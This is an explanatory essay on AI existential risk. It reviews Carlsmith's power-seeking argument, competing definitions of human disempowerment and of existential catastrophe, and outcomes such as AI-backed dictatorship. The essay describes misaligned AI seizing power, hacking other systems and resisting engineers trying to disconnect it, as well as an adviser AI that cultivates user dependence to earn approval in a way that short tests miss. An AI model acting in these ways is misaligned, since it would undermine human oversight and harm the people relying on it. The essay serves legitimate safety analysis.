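# Bad long-term outcomes of advanced AI that do not involve human disempowerment

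## The six-premise argument and the outcomes it sets aside

Advanced AI could leave humanity with a permanently bad future even if people never lose control of it. Suppose a government builds AI systems that always do exactly what its leaders ask, and people continue to make every important decision. The systems replace soldiers, police officers and civil servants, so the leaders no longer depend on anyone who might refuse an order. The leaders use AI to read all private messages, and they choose successors who will keep the state's doctrine unchanged. Several centuries later, that doctrine governs the whole world, and nobody outside the leadership can change it.

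An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's long-term future, although philosophers and AI researchers disagree about the exact definition. In the best-known argument that AI could cause one, unlike in the story above, AI systems with objectives that nobody intended seize power and humans never get it back. That argument does not cover a lasting dictatorship run by people, suffering on a vast scale under human rule, or a comfortable civilisation that loses most of the value it could have had. Judging how much these outcomes might add to the risk first requires knowing what the argument does cover.

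In April 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a leading version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises, and he assigned a probability to each. Critics still work from his list. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats it as the main formulation to rebut and gives the premises the short labels used below.

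### Misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend the behaviour and the system's objectives caused it. If a trading program buys the wrong share because it misjudged the market, its behaviour is not misaligned, because it was still trying to make money for its owner. Carlsmith contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. That behaviour is misaligned and may do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten the whole future. The danger grows if the system breaks into other computers to serve that town better, or resists the engineers who come to disconnect it. This is misaligned power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep power in unintended ways because of problems with the system's objectives.

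The reason to expect such behaviour is that power helps with almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives a small-scale example in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of nearby blocks and ramps because this usually helped them win.

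Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would affect those plans.

### The premises and their probabilities

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true. If 30% of days are cloudy and it rains on half of the cloudy days, then 30% × 50% = 15% of days are both cloudy and rainy. Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities in the same way gives the probability that all six premises are true. These figures are credences, or measures of how strongly Carlsmith believed each premise in 2021.

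| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
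| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. Most of the reduction comes from the premises on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. On alignment, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would behave well in every possible situation, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Developers might train away most visible power-seeking, and ordinary testing might catch much of the rest. On disempowerment, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane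 Katrina, is still far from the loss of human control everywhere. Governments and companies would have strong reasons to respond before the harm went that far. By his own account, he had thought least about the 95% he gave the last premise.

He was uncertain about these estimates. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Anyone certain that such systems will exist well before 2070 can drop the first premise's 65%, and the remaining five probabilities multiply to about 8%.

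Some readers of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) objected to its method. Commenting on it, Rob Bensinger argued that a long list of premises drives almost any probability down, because people hesitate to give any single step a figure near 100%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Carlsmith's argument does require several separate things to go wrong. Carlsmith checked his estimate by compressing the chain into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again come to about 5%. As he admitted, this offers little reassurance, because he already knew his first answer.

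In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised the total to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. His most recent estimate, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), is a "double-digit" probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building destroys humanity's entire future. He gave no end date and no chain of premises, so this figure cannot simply replace the 5%. The surrounding text is about extinction and full-scale disempowerment, and the post mentions AI-powered authoritarianism as a different threat he also cares about.

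### What the disempowerment premise requires

A future satisfies the premise on disempowerment and the one after it only if it meets four conditions. AI systems must seek power because of faulty objectives, they must take it from nearly all humans, and the loss must be permanent. In discussing the last premise, Carlsmith adds that the disempowerment must be unintentional, so a future in which humanity deliberately handed power to AI systems would not count. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, provided people choose it knowing what they are doing. His estimate would also exclude a disaster that resulted from people choosing it foolishly.

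The argument does not require a single dominant AI or a violent takeover, though people often associate both with AI takeover. Many competing systems could together disempower humans. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say over their future even though no single human rules the world. Misaligned systems might also gain much of their power by selling useful goods and services.

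The dictatorship described at the start would leave almost everyone powerless, and in some senses it disempowers humanity. It still fails Carlsmith's test because the leaders are the ones seeking power, and their AI systems have the objectives their designers intended.

### The stated exclusions

Carlsmith acknowledges these limits at the outset, writing that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI", including other ways it could cause an existential catastrophe. He later says that much of the broader challenge of making AI go well, which would include making its effects just and fair, is beyond his scope. In a footnote to the final estimate, he excludes cases in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways" and cases in which misalignment leads to existential catastrophe without any power-seeking.

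He justifies the second of these exclusions by arguing that a system that does not try to gain or keep power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not fight back when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why humans would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. The argument is reasonable for a malfunction that everybody wants to fix, but it does not cover cases where the people in charge like what the system is doing, or where nobody recognises the result as a loss.

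In April 2021, Haydn Belfield challenged the exclusion of human misuse in a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Carlsmith had listed eleven mechanisms by which an AI system might gain power, including hacking, money, computing resources and social influence. Belfield judged that ten of them would serve a small group of people in control of advanced AI just as well, and asked why it should matter so much whether the new rulers are machines. Carlsmith replied that misuse worried him too, but that he had wanted to concentrate on misalignment and would leave the comparison for another time. The practical difference he gave was that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant.

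Technical work that makes AI systems obedient lowers the probability of Carlsmith's premises on alignment difficulty and power-seeking, but an obedient system is also what a would-be dictator needs. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this tension as a dilemma, one horn of which is takeover by misaligned AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) classes misaligned power-seeking as one part of the wider danger of losing control of AI. Misuse by people is a separate pathway, and some scholars add another that runs through the interaction of many AI systems.

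Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound even for the route he studies, because multiplying the six credences gives the probability that every premise is true, and a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a developer might accidentally release a system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

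### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Carlsmith's last premise is that if misaligned AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, an existential catastrophe has happened. This makes disempowerment sufficient for an existential catastrophe, but Carlsmith does not claim that it is necessary, which leaves open whether AI could cause one without disempowering people. An estimate of the risk from disempowerment can reasonably exclude such outcomes, but it does not cover the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI.

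The missing part is easy to see in symbols. Let D stand for disempowerment by the route in the first five premises, and C for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Then

P(C) = P(D) × P(C given D) + P(not D) × P(C given not D).

Carlsmith estimates the probability of catastrophe through human disempowerment as 5.4% × 95%, but gives no estimate for catastrophe without disempowerment. Futures without disempowerment have a probability of nearly 95%, so even a 2% chance of catastrophe in them would add almost two percentage points to the total.

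So pointing to a human dictatorship does not refute Carlsmith. To attack the last premise, a critic has to deny that disempowerment is sufficient for an existential catastrophe. One position Thorstad lists does this by holding that the minds that replace humans might be wiser and more numerous. Thorstad himself disputes the middle of the argument. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Advocates of the argument must therefore show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power, and he thinks they have not shown this. If he is right, a takeover by misaligned AI becomes less likely, but a dictatorship with obedient machines stays as likely as before, because those machines need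 no desire for power.

How much the omitted outcomes matter depends on their value as well as their probability. Expected value combines the two by averaging the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 100 and a future under misaligned AI is worth 0. A 5% chance of an AI takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 95. A further 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 10 lowers it to 90.5, nearly as large a drop as the one from the takeover. A future full of suffering might be worth less than nothing. If it were worth −100, a 5% chance of it in place of the flourishing future would lower the expected value by 10 points, twice as much as the takeover does.

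Readers do mistake the risk from one route for the total risk from AI. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary written for people who have not read Carlsmith, gives advanced AI a roughly 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, without saying that the estimate covers only one route. Shorthand encourages this mistake. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith himself shortened "existential risk from misaligned AI" to "AI risk", which is harmless where he defines it but misleading when the number is quoted without the definition. Wei Dai had warned him of something similar in a June 2021 comment on the draft. A narrow category leaves some dangers out of the estimate, and the smaller number can give a false sense of security unless the author also states the total.

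*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, gives two estimates that assume developers build artificial general intelligence by 2070. It puts the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6%, and the probability of one from any cause related to such AI at about 12%.

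## What counts as human disempowerment

Carlsmith's premise on disempowerment does not cover the dictatorship described at the start. Other writers define disempowerment more broadly, and under some of their definitions the dictator's subjects are disempowered. The definitions differ on which kind of power people must lose and who must take it from them.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

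The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), separates three senses of the word.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. One person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do, and such power can be harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach does not dominate the players, because they agree to this and benefit from it. A ruler who can imprison anyone at will and answers to nobody does dominate the population. On some views, this is true even if the ruler never uses that power. Bales thinks sufficiently powerful AI systems would probably dominate humans in this weak sense, but he concentrates on the harder question of whether they would use their power.

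Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, which requires food, shelter, friendships and something worthwhile to do. People can be incapacitated without being given orders. For example, they could starve if AI systems took most of the world's farmland for their own projects.

Disenfranchisement, as Bales uses the term, is the loss of influence over the course of civilisation by humanity as a species. When it is complete, civilisation is not steered by democratic consultation, the whims of a single dictator, or any other process in which humans play a central role. Humanity is therefore not fully disenfranchised if a human dictator rules the world, even though everyone else has lost their say.

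People can suffer one of these losses without the others. Suppose AI systems leave Earth to humans, who govern it well, but take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Nobody orders the humans about and they live good lives, but they have a say in almost nothing that happens in the galaxy. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement. He leaves open whether it is also disempowerment, because he thinks that depends partly on how undesirable the situation is.

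### How much power AI would need

Bales distinguishes two kinds of power to show that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it. Illegitimate power over people is always to their detriment, but the ability to get things done need not be. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes richer and more influential, and the patients gain too. Instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power, concerns the ability to get things done. Anyone who argues from it to human disempowerment has to explain why AI systems would gain that ability to humanity's detriment.

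One explanation is that AI systems would control people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales thinks this explanation works only for systems of middling strength, because a weak system could not control humanity, and a very strong one would do the work better itself and have little to fear from people. Force would also have to serve the system better than trade. A rich AI system could hire people instead, and it could protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies from them, as governments already do.

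The other explanation is that AI systems would take the resources people need. This could happen even if humans were neither useful nor threatening to the systems, but only if the systems' goals required a great deal of resources. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use all of the world's land and energy, while one whose goal is to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has no use for most of it.

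Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. He lists ten claims that matter to the case for human disempowerment, including that AI systems will far outperform humans at relevant tasks, that some will have goals of vast scope, and that humans will voluntarily hand them a lot of power. Not all ten have to be true. He thinks the case is fairly strong if the strongest versions of the claims are true, but he calls the existing arguments for those versions speculative. Thorstad says one way to resist the whole argument is to distinguish the kinds of disempowerment and then doubt that the worst kind will happen.

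*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) proves that the gains from trade with humans fall to zero as an AI system stops depending on them, which makes trade less reassuring. In a biological parallel, most complex cells need mitochondria for energy, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary. The argument assumes that AI systems have insatiable goals and want resources that humans hold. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption could be false, so it does not resolve Bales's main doubt.

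### Disempowerment by other humans

The philosopher Leonard Dung uses a broader definition in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He defines permanent disempowerment as any condition, including extinction, in which humanity can never again determine its own future. He adds that humans disempower other humans when they control what those others can do, which is true of the dictator's subjects.

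Dung's own five-premise argument, however, has a narrower conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. If humans survive, he expects all of them to be in the position relative to AI that chimpanzees are now in relative to humans. A dictator in command of AI would not be in that position. Dung notes that the risk of people using powerful AI to seize control of humanity could support a separate argument, but he does not pursue it. When a reader complained that the paper's central notion was unclear, Dung agreed and said he mainly had in mind extinction or perpetual oppression, the second of which a human regime could also impose.

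Much of this confusion comes from treating humanity as one person who either has control or lacks it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, a claim about control makes sense only if it specifies who has control and at what level. In a dictatorship, for example, the dictator controls the state, while a subject may control what her family eats for dinner but not the laws she lives under.

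Under their definition, humans can also lose control without AI gaining it. If thousands of automated trading systems made food prices swing so wildly that no government could keep shops stocked, people would have lost control of their food supply even though no AI controlled it.

### Nominal and effective control

An official who signs every document her assistant puts in front of her has nominal control, meaning the formal right to decide. She has effective control only if the outcome depends on what she wants. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could end up in her situation without AI systems seizing power.

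"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests because they could not run without people. In the economy, companies that replace staff with cheaper and better AI systems outcompete those that do not. People lose their wages first and then their part in business decisions. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk about. Customs that left people unable to work used to weaken the societies that adopted them, but this no longer happens once machines do the work.

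A government that draws its revenue from automated companies also has less reason to please voters than one that depends on their labour and taxes. Elections continue and politicians still pass laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing ones mean. Each of these changes makes the others easier. For example, ministers can more easily stop using their own judgement in a culture that treats human judgement as outdated.

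An AI system that only gives advice can shift control in this way, even though people can always ignore the advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose reliance on an adviser grows with use. If the adviser earns a reward each time the person approves of its answer, and the relationship lasts long enough, its best strategy is to make the person more reliant. In one worked example, the best strategy does this in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen, so a fifteen-round test would miss the problem.

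*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and permanently losing every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet this definition. A country that lets AI run its electricity grid keeps effective control if its engineers could take over again within a year. If nobody alive understands the grid or can train someone to run it, a minister's right to switch off the AI gives the country very little control.

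### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but disputes that everyone would. Suppose that of every $100 of income today, $60 goes to workers and $40 to owners of capital. If AI replaces all the workers but cannot own anything, the whole $100 goes to the owners. Humans as a group still receive all the income, but a family without savings receives none.

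The post makes a similar point about politics. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, these people can ask for truthful advice, learn that they are about to lose control, and agree to prevent it. The author guesses that all humans being disempowered even though alignment succeeds technically is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The author also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good for people, and that a gradual problem would leave time to respond.

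Replying to a critic in the discussion of the post, Jan Kulveit wrote that government AI systems will probably serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge of them. He compared those people to the British monarch, who has little say over the taxes collected in his name. Kulveit argued that officials will merely approve the AI's decisions if it serves the state as an institution, and that a republic will become a personal dictatorship if the AI serves a particular person, such as the US president.

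His example of the English monarchy drew the objection that Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual administrative decline. The post's author also asked why leaders would not see what was happening and change the AI's goals. One reply in the paper's defense was that a leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and that rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar deals.

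Ownership protects people only as long as a state enforces their property rights. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but in an economy without wages, someone whose shares the government confiscates has nothing left. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether owning the AI systems would keep people rich and powerful, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud supported setting up such protections but doubted that governments would let citizens have AI capable of organising effective protest. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also identifies the decisive question as whether laws still bind after people have lost the leverage to defend them.

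Another criticism is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects protest, counter-protest and possibly major conflict, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set them off. Such resistance would make a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but the people resisting could still lose, and a government with automated police would have an obvious advantage.

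After this exchange, the critic still has a strong case that aligned AI would keep some humans in charge. If the critic is right, gradual disempowerment mostly ends with a small elite ruling everyone else, an outcome Carlsmith sets aside in his argument.

### Five test cases

The table applies Bales's three senses and Carlsmith's premise to five futures, all of them permanent. It considers only what happens to humans.

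| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Carlsmith's premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator commands obedient AI | Yes, for everyone else | Depends on how harsh the regime is | No, because a human still steers civilisation | No, because the AI has the objectives its designers intended |
| Officials approve whatever their AI advises | Possibly, if the AI can ignore people's interests | No, if daily life stays good | Yes, once officials can no longer choose otherwise | Only if the AI gained its influence through misaligned power-seeking |
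| A people knowingly hands power to AI | No, if consent makes the power legitimate | No, if daily life stays good | Yes | No, because people chose it |
| A democracy mistreats digital minds | No | No | No | No |
| A free and happy people wastes most of its prospects | No | No | No | No |

Whether rule by a dictator counts as human disempowerment depends on whether the definition concerns most individuals or humanity as a whole. Nearly everyone lives under domination, but humanity still directs its own future through one person.

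For the officials, the answer depends on how they came to rely on their adviser. Suppose the designers wanted good advice but rewarded the adviser for approval, and it learned to make the officials dependent, as in Oberman's model. That is misaligned power-seeking, and it could satisfy Carlsmith's premise if it permanently disempowered nearly everyone. If instead the adviser never sought influence, and the officials stopped thinking for themselves because it was always right, Carlsmith's premise would not apply, even though civilisation's course would depend on humans just as little. An outside observer might find it very hard to tell the two cases apart.

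Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human because people are a central part of them, though he notes that this does not make them harmless. A ministry staffed entirely by AI systems, with one human minister to sign the papers, is hard to classify by this test. The law may treat it as the same ministry while AI systems replace its staff, so there may be no particular day on which it changes from a human institution to an artificial one.

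Whether the voluntary handover counts as disempowerment also depends on the definition. It disenfranchises humanity in Bales's sense, but Carlsmith's definition excludes it because it is not imposed on humans against their will. The table simplifies the question of consent, since a permanent handover also binds people not yet born, who never agreed to it. Bales considers a related case, a mixed society in which AI systems have most of the influence. He thinks this might be just once the society existed, if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, but it would not follow that people should create such a society.

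The last two cases do not count as human disempowerment under any of these definitions. The citizens of the democracy vote, live well and decide where civilisation goes, although their decisions may be terrible for minds that run on computers. The free and happy people could pursue a far better future but do not.

### Widening the definition

Dropping the requirement that AI systems take the power would be one way to close the gap in Carlsmith's argument. Permanent disempowerment would then mean that nearly all humans permanently lose their say over the future, whoever takes it. This definition would cover the dictator, but adopting it would change much more than one premise.

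A definition of human disempowerment has to specify how few rulers are too few. A ruling party of 100,000 people in a world of eight billion would leave more than 99.99% of humanity without a say. But most people in history have also had almost no influence over the course of civilisation, and few would call every medieval kingdom a case of permanent disempowerment, mainly because the descendants of many medieval peasants eventually got the vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* measures influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A world ruled by one dictator could score close to 1 if humanity counts as a single agent, and close to 0 if the score is an average over individuals.

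The wider premise would also no longer follow naturally from the earlier ones, because Carlsmith's premises on alignment difficulty and power-seeking concern AI that defies its designers. Estimating the risk of dictatorship requires different premises about who controls AI, whether they would seize power and whether anyone could stop them. Carlsmith's 95% estimate for his last premise would need revisiting too, because he was judging what would happen under misaligned AI, whereas human rulers might be cruel, negligent or fairly benevolent.

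These problems are manageable, and a wide definition may be the right one for someone who mainly cares about whether ordinary people keep a say. But a wide definition still doesn't cover the last two cases in the table. Counting digital minds as part of humanity would cover the digital minds that the democracy mistreats. However, if the AI systems that took over were also digital minds, part of humanity would then still be in power.

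The free and happy people are a harder case, because nobody has taken anything from them. They have the power to reach the best future but choose not to use it. Calling them disempowered would make the word mean little more than ending up with a bad future, and Carlsmith's last premise would then be true by definition.

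## Definitions of existential catastrophe

People could be free and happy and keep all their power, yet their future might contain only a small part of the value it could have had. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Carlsmith loosely defines one as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take, but he invites readers to use their own definition. Other writers have offered narrower and more exact definitions.

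### Premature extinction

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves revises this definition. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. It is also not a catastrophe in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or if people leave Earth and live well on other planets. Greaves's revised definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". If AI systems replaced humans, this would count as an existential catastrophe only if the systems lacked intelligence or sentience.

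With this definition, scientists can study the probability of extinction without first agreeing on what makes a future good. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, mentions a broader meaning of "existential risk" that includes dystopias, but uses the term only for extinction. The narrower meaning is fine in a review of extinction, but as a general definition it misclassifies some disasters.

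Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, watches everyone and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops farming for decades and the last people die. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the regime had done most of the damage thousands of years earlier and some other accident would have killed the last people if the volcano had not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend using "extinction risk" for the risk of extinction and looking for a wider definition of "existential risk".

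### Loss of potential

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, he included outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refined this to the premature extinction of such life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". Because of the word "desirable", the definition can cover a world empire with enormous potential for further development, if all of that development would be bad.

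Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. It defines these classes in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature it could ever achieve.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers |
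| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them |

Flawed realization can occur without humans losing control. In one form, which Bostrom calls unconsummated realization, a civilisation acquires mature technology but achieves little of value with it. His example is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced people, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Humans might bring that about deliberately, believing the machines to be conscious. A permanent dictatorship would also be a flawed realization if it reached technological maturity. If the dictator banned research to protect the regime, it would be permanent stagnation instead.

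In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a shorter definition than Bostrom's. He sorts these catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. By "humanity" he also means any new moral agents that humans give rise to. *Are existential risks just about humanity* considers a definition that replaces humanity's potential with the potential for value in the universe, but finds problems with that too.

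Ord does not require the destruction to be complete. A few minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery might survive, as long as very little of the potential remains. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes adding "the vast majority of" to his definition and calling smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes".

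An existential catastrophe does not have to look like a disaster at the time. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now, then merely locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer that day, but the decision may determine the course of their life. Ord also allows for dystopias that the people living in them want.

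### What does "potential" mean?

Ord chose not to say exactly how the futures open to humanity determine its potential. A natural first attempt is to define potential as the value of the best future still possible. Potential so defined can fall but never rise. For example, someone who stays home from a party may permanently lose the future in which she spends her life with a person she would have met there.

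Greaves tests this reading with a case she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology leaves people only about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing it. Otherwise, it lasts until humanity dies out. Since people could still overthrow the regime and go on to flourish, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. On this reading, humanity has therefore lost none of its potential, which is hard to believe when the regime is about 99% likely to last.

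Dismissing a 1% chance as too small to matter does not help, because the definition then rests on probability rather than possibility, and someone has to decide how much each probability counts. A strict reading of possibility also counts too many futures as open. Greaves points out that a freak quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity atom by atom after its extinction, so even extinction might not reduce the value of the best possible future.

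Carlsmith makes a similar point in footnote 164 of his 2021 report. Very good futures remain open to a totalitarian regime, or to AI systems in power, in the sense that they could choose them if they wanted to. He adds that jumping out of a window is open to him in the same sense, though he won't do it. If potential meant the best future anyone could still choose, even a takeover by misaligned AI might leave it intact, because the AI systems could still choose a very good future. The problem therefore affects his own last premise, that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as much as it affects claims about dictatorships.

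Ord mentions in a note that potential could instead be defined as the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves rejects this too. Under the best possible policy, a dictator would release the prisoners, restore elections and retire. The future would then look almost as good as it did before the coup, so the coup would have destroyed little potential. Permanent dictatorships are worrying because nobody expects dictators to follow the best policy, but this definition assumes that they would.

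A defender could reply that "humanity" should here mean the dictator's subjects. They could achieve little against a secure regime however well they behaved, so the takeover would count as an existential catastrophe. But this reply requires deciding whose choices to treat as fixed. If they are the choices of whoever holds power, the free and happy people create a puzzle, because they hold power themselves and their own choices would be treated as fixed.

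Greaves concludes that the best way to make "potential" precise is to define it as expected value, and that talking about expected value from the start would be less confusing.

### Actual and expected value

Greaves first considers a definition based on what actually happens, rather than on expectations. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. In the escape-hatch case, the takeover is a catastrophe if the regime survives but not if the people overthrow it. Nobody can know at the time which will happen, but an observer can still estimate the risk and say that the takeover has a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe.

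This definition has the odd consequence that a trivial act can be an existential catastrophe. If you help a stranger across the road, the short delay may change whom he meets and which children are later born. If one of their descendants becomes a permanent dictator a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, would exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the loss from human extinction or a permanent dictatorship comes in the ages that follow. A better fix is to count only losses that are reasonably predictable, which brings the definition close to one based on expected value.

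Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed such a definition in 2015, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100, that extinction and life under the regime are both worth 0, and that the expected value of the future is 80 before the takeover. Afterwards there is a 1% chance of escape, so the expected value falls to 1 and the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. If people do escape, the value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a large rise an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

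If the chance of escape instead disappears, the value falls from 1 to 0. They accept that this would be another existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining value has gone. The loss is only 1 point, compared with 79 for the takeover. An event can therefore count as an existential catastrophe whether much or little value was at stake when it happened.

### Greaves's formula

Greaves states the expected-value definition more exactly. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

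E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

- V is the value of a possible future. It includes the welfare of animals and digital minds insofar as humanity's survival makes a difference to it.
- p is the set of probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports at a given time, and E[V, p] is the expected value of the future calculated with them.
- p_C is the same set of probabilities adjusted on the supposition that C happens.
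- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is the set of probabilities adjusted on that supposition.
- α is a large fraction below 1.

The left side is the value lost through C. The bracket on the right is the value that would be lost if humanity painlessly died out today. So C counts as an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of the value that extinction would remove.

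If the future has an expected value of 80 and extinction has a value of 0, a permanent dictatorship that reduced the expected value to 12 would cause a loss of 68, or 85% of the loss from extinction. The choice of zero point doesn't affect this percentage, because the formula compares differences in value. Adding 1,000 to every value, for example, still gives 85%.

The dictatorship now counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable, and she thinks some arbitrariness is proper because the concept itself is vague. Ord's remark that very little potential remains fits 90% better. A high α limits the term to outcomes nearly as bad as extinction, and lowering it adds regimes under which people still have tolerable lives.

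Whether a dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how good the future was expected to be beforehand. If a pessimistic evaluator puts the expected value of the future at 20 instead of 80, a dictatorship worth 12 removes only 40% of it and counts under neither threshold. Carlsmith also raises this difficulty in footnote 164, noting that a definition based on expected value requires further premises about how much value the future has now.

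### A catastrophe and the discovery of one

The formula does not specify how to adjust the probabilities if we suppose that C happens. Comparing people's expectations before and after the event would not work, because extinction would leave nobody to have expectations, and the subjects of a permanent dictatorship might never learn that it is permanent.

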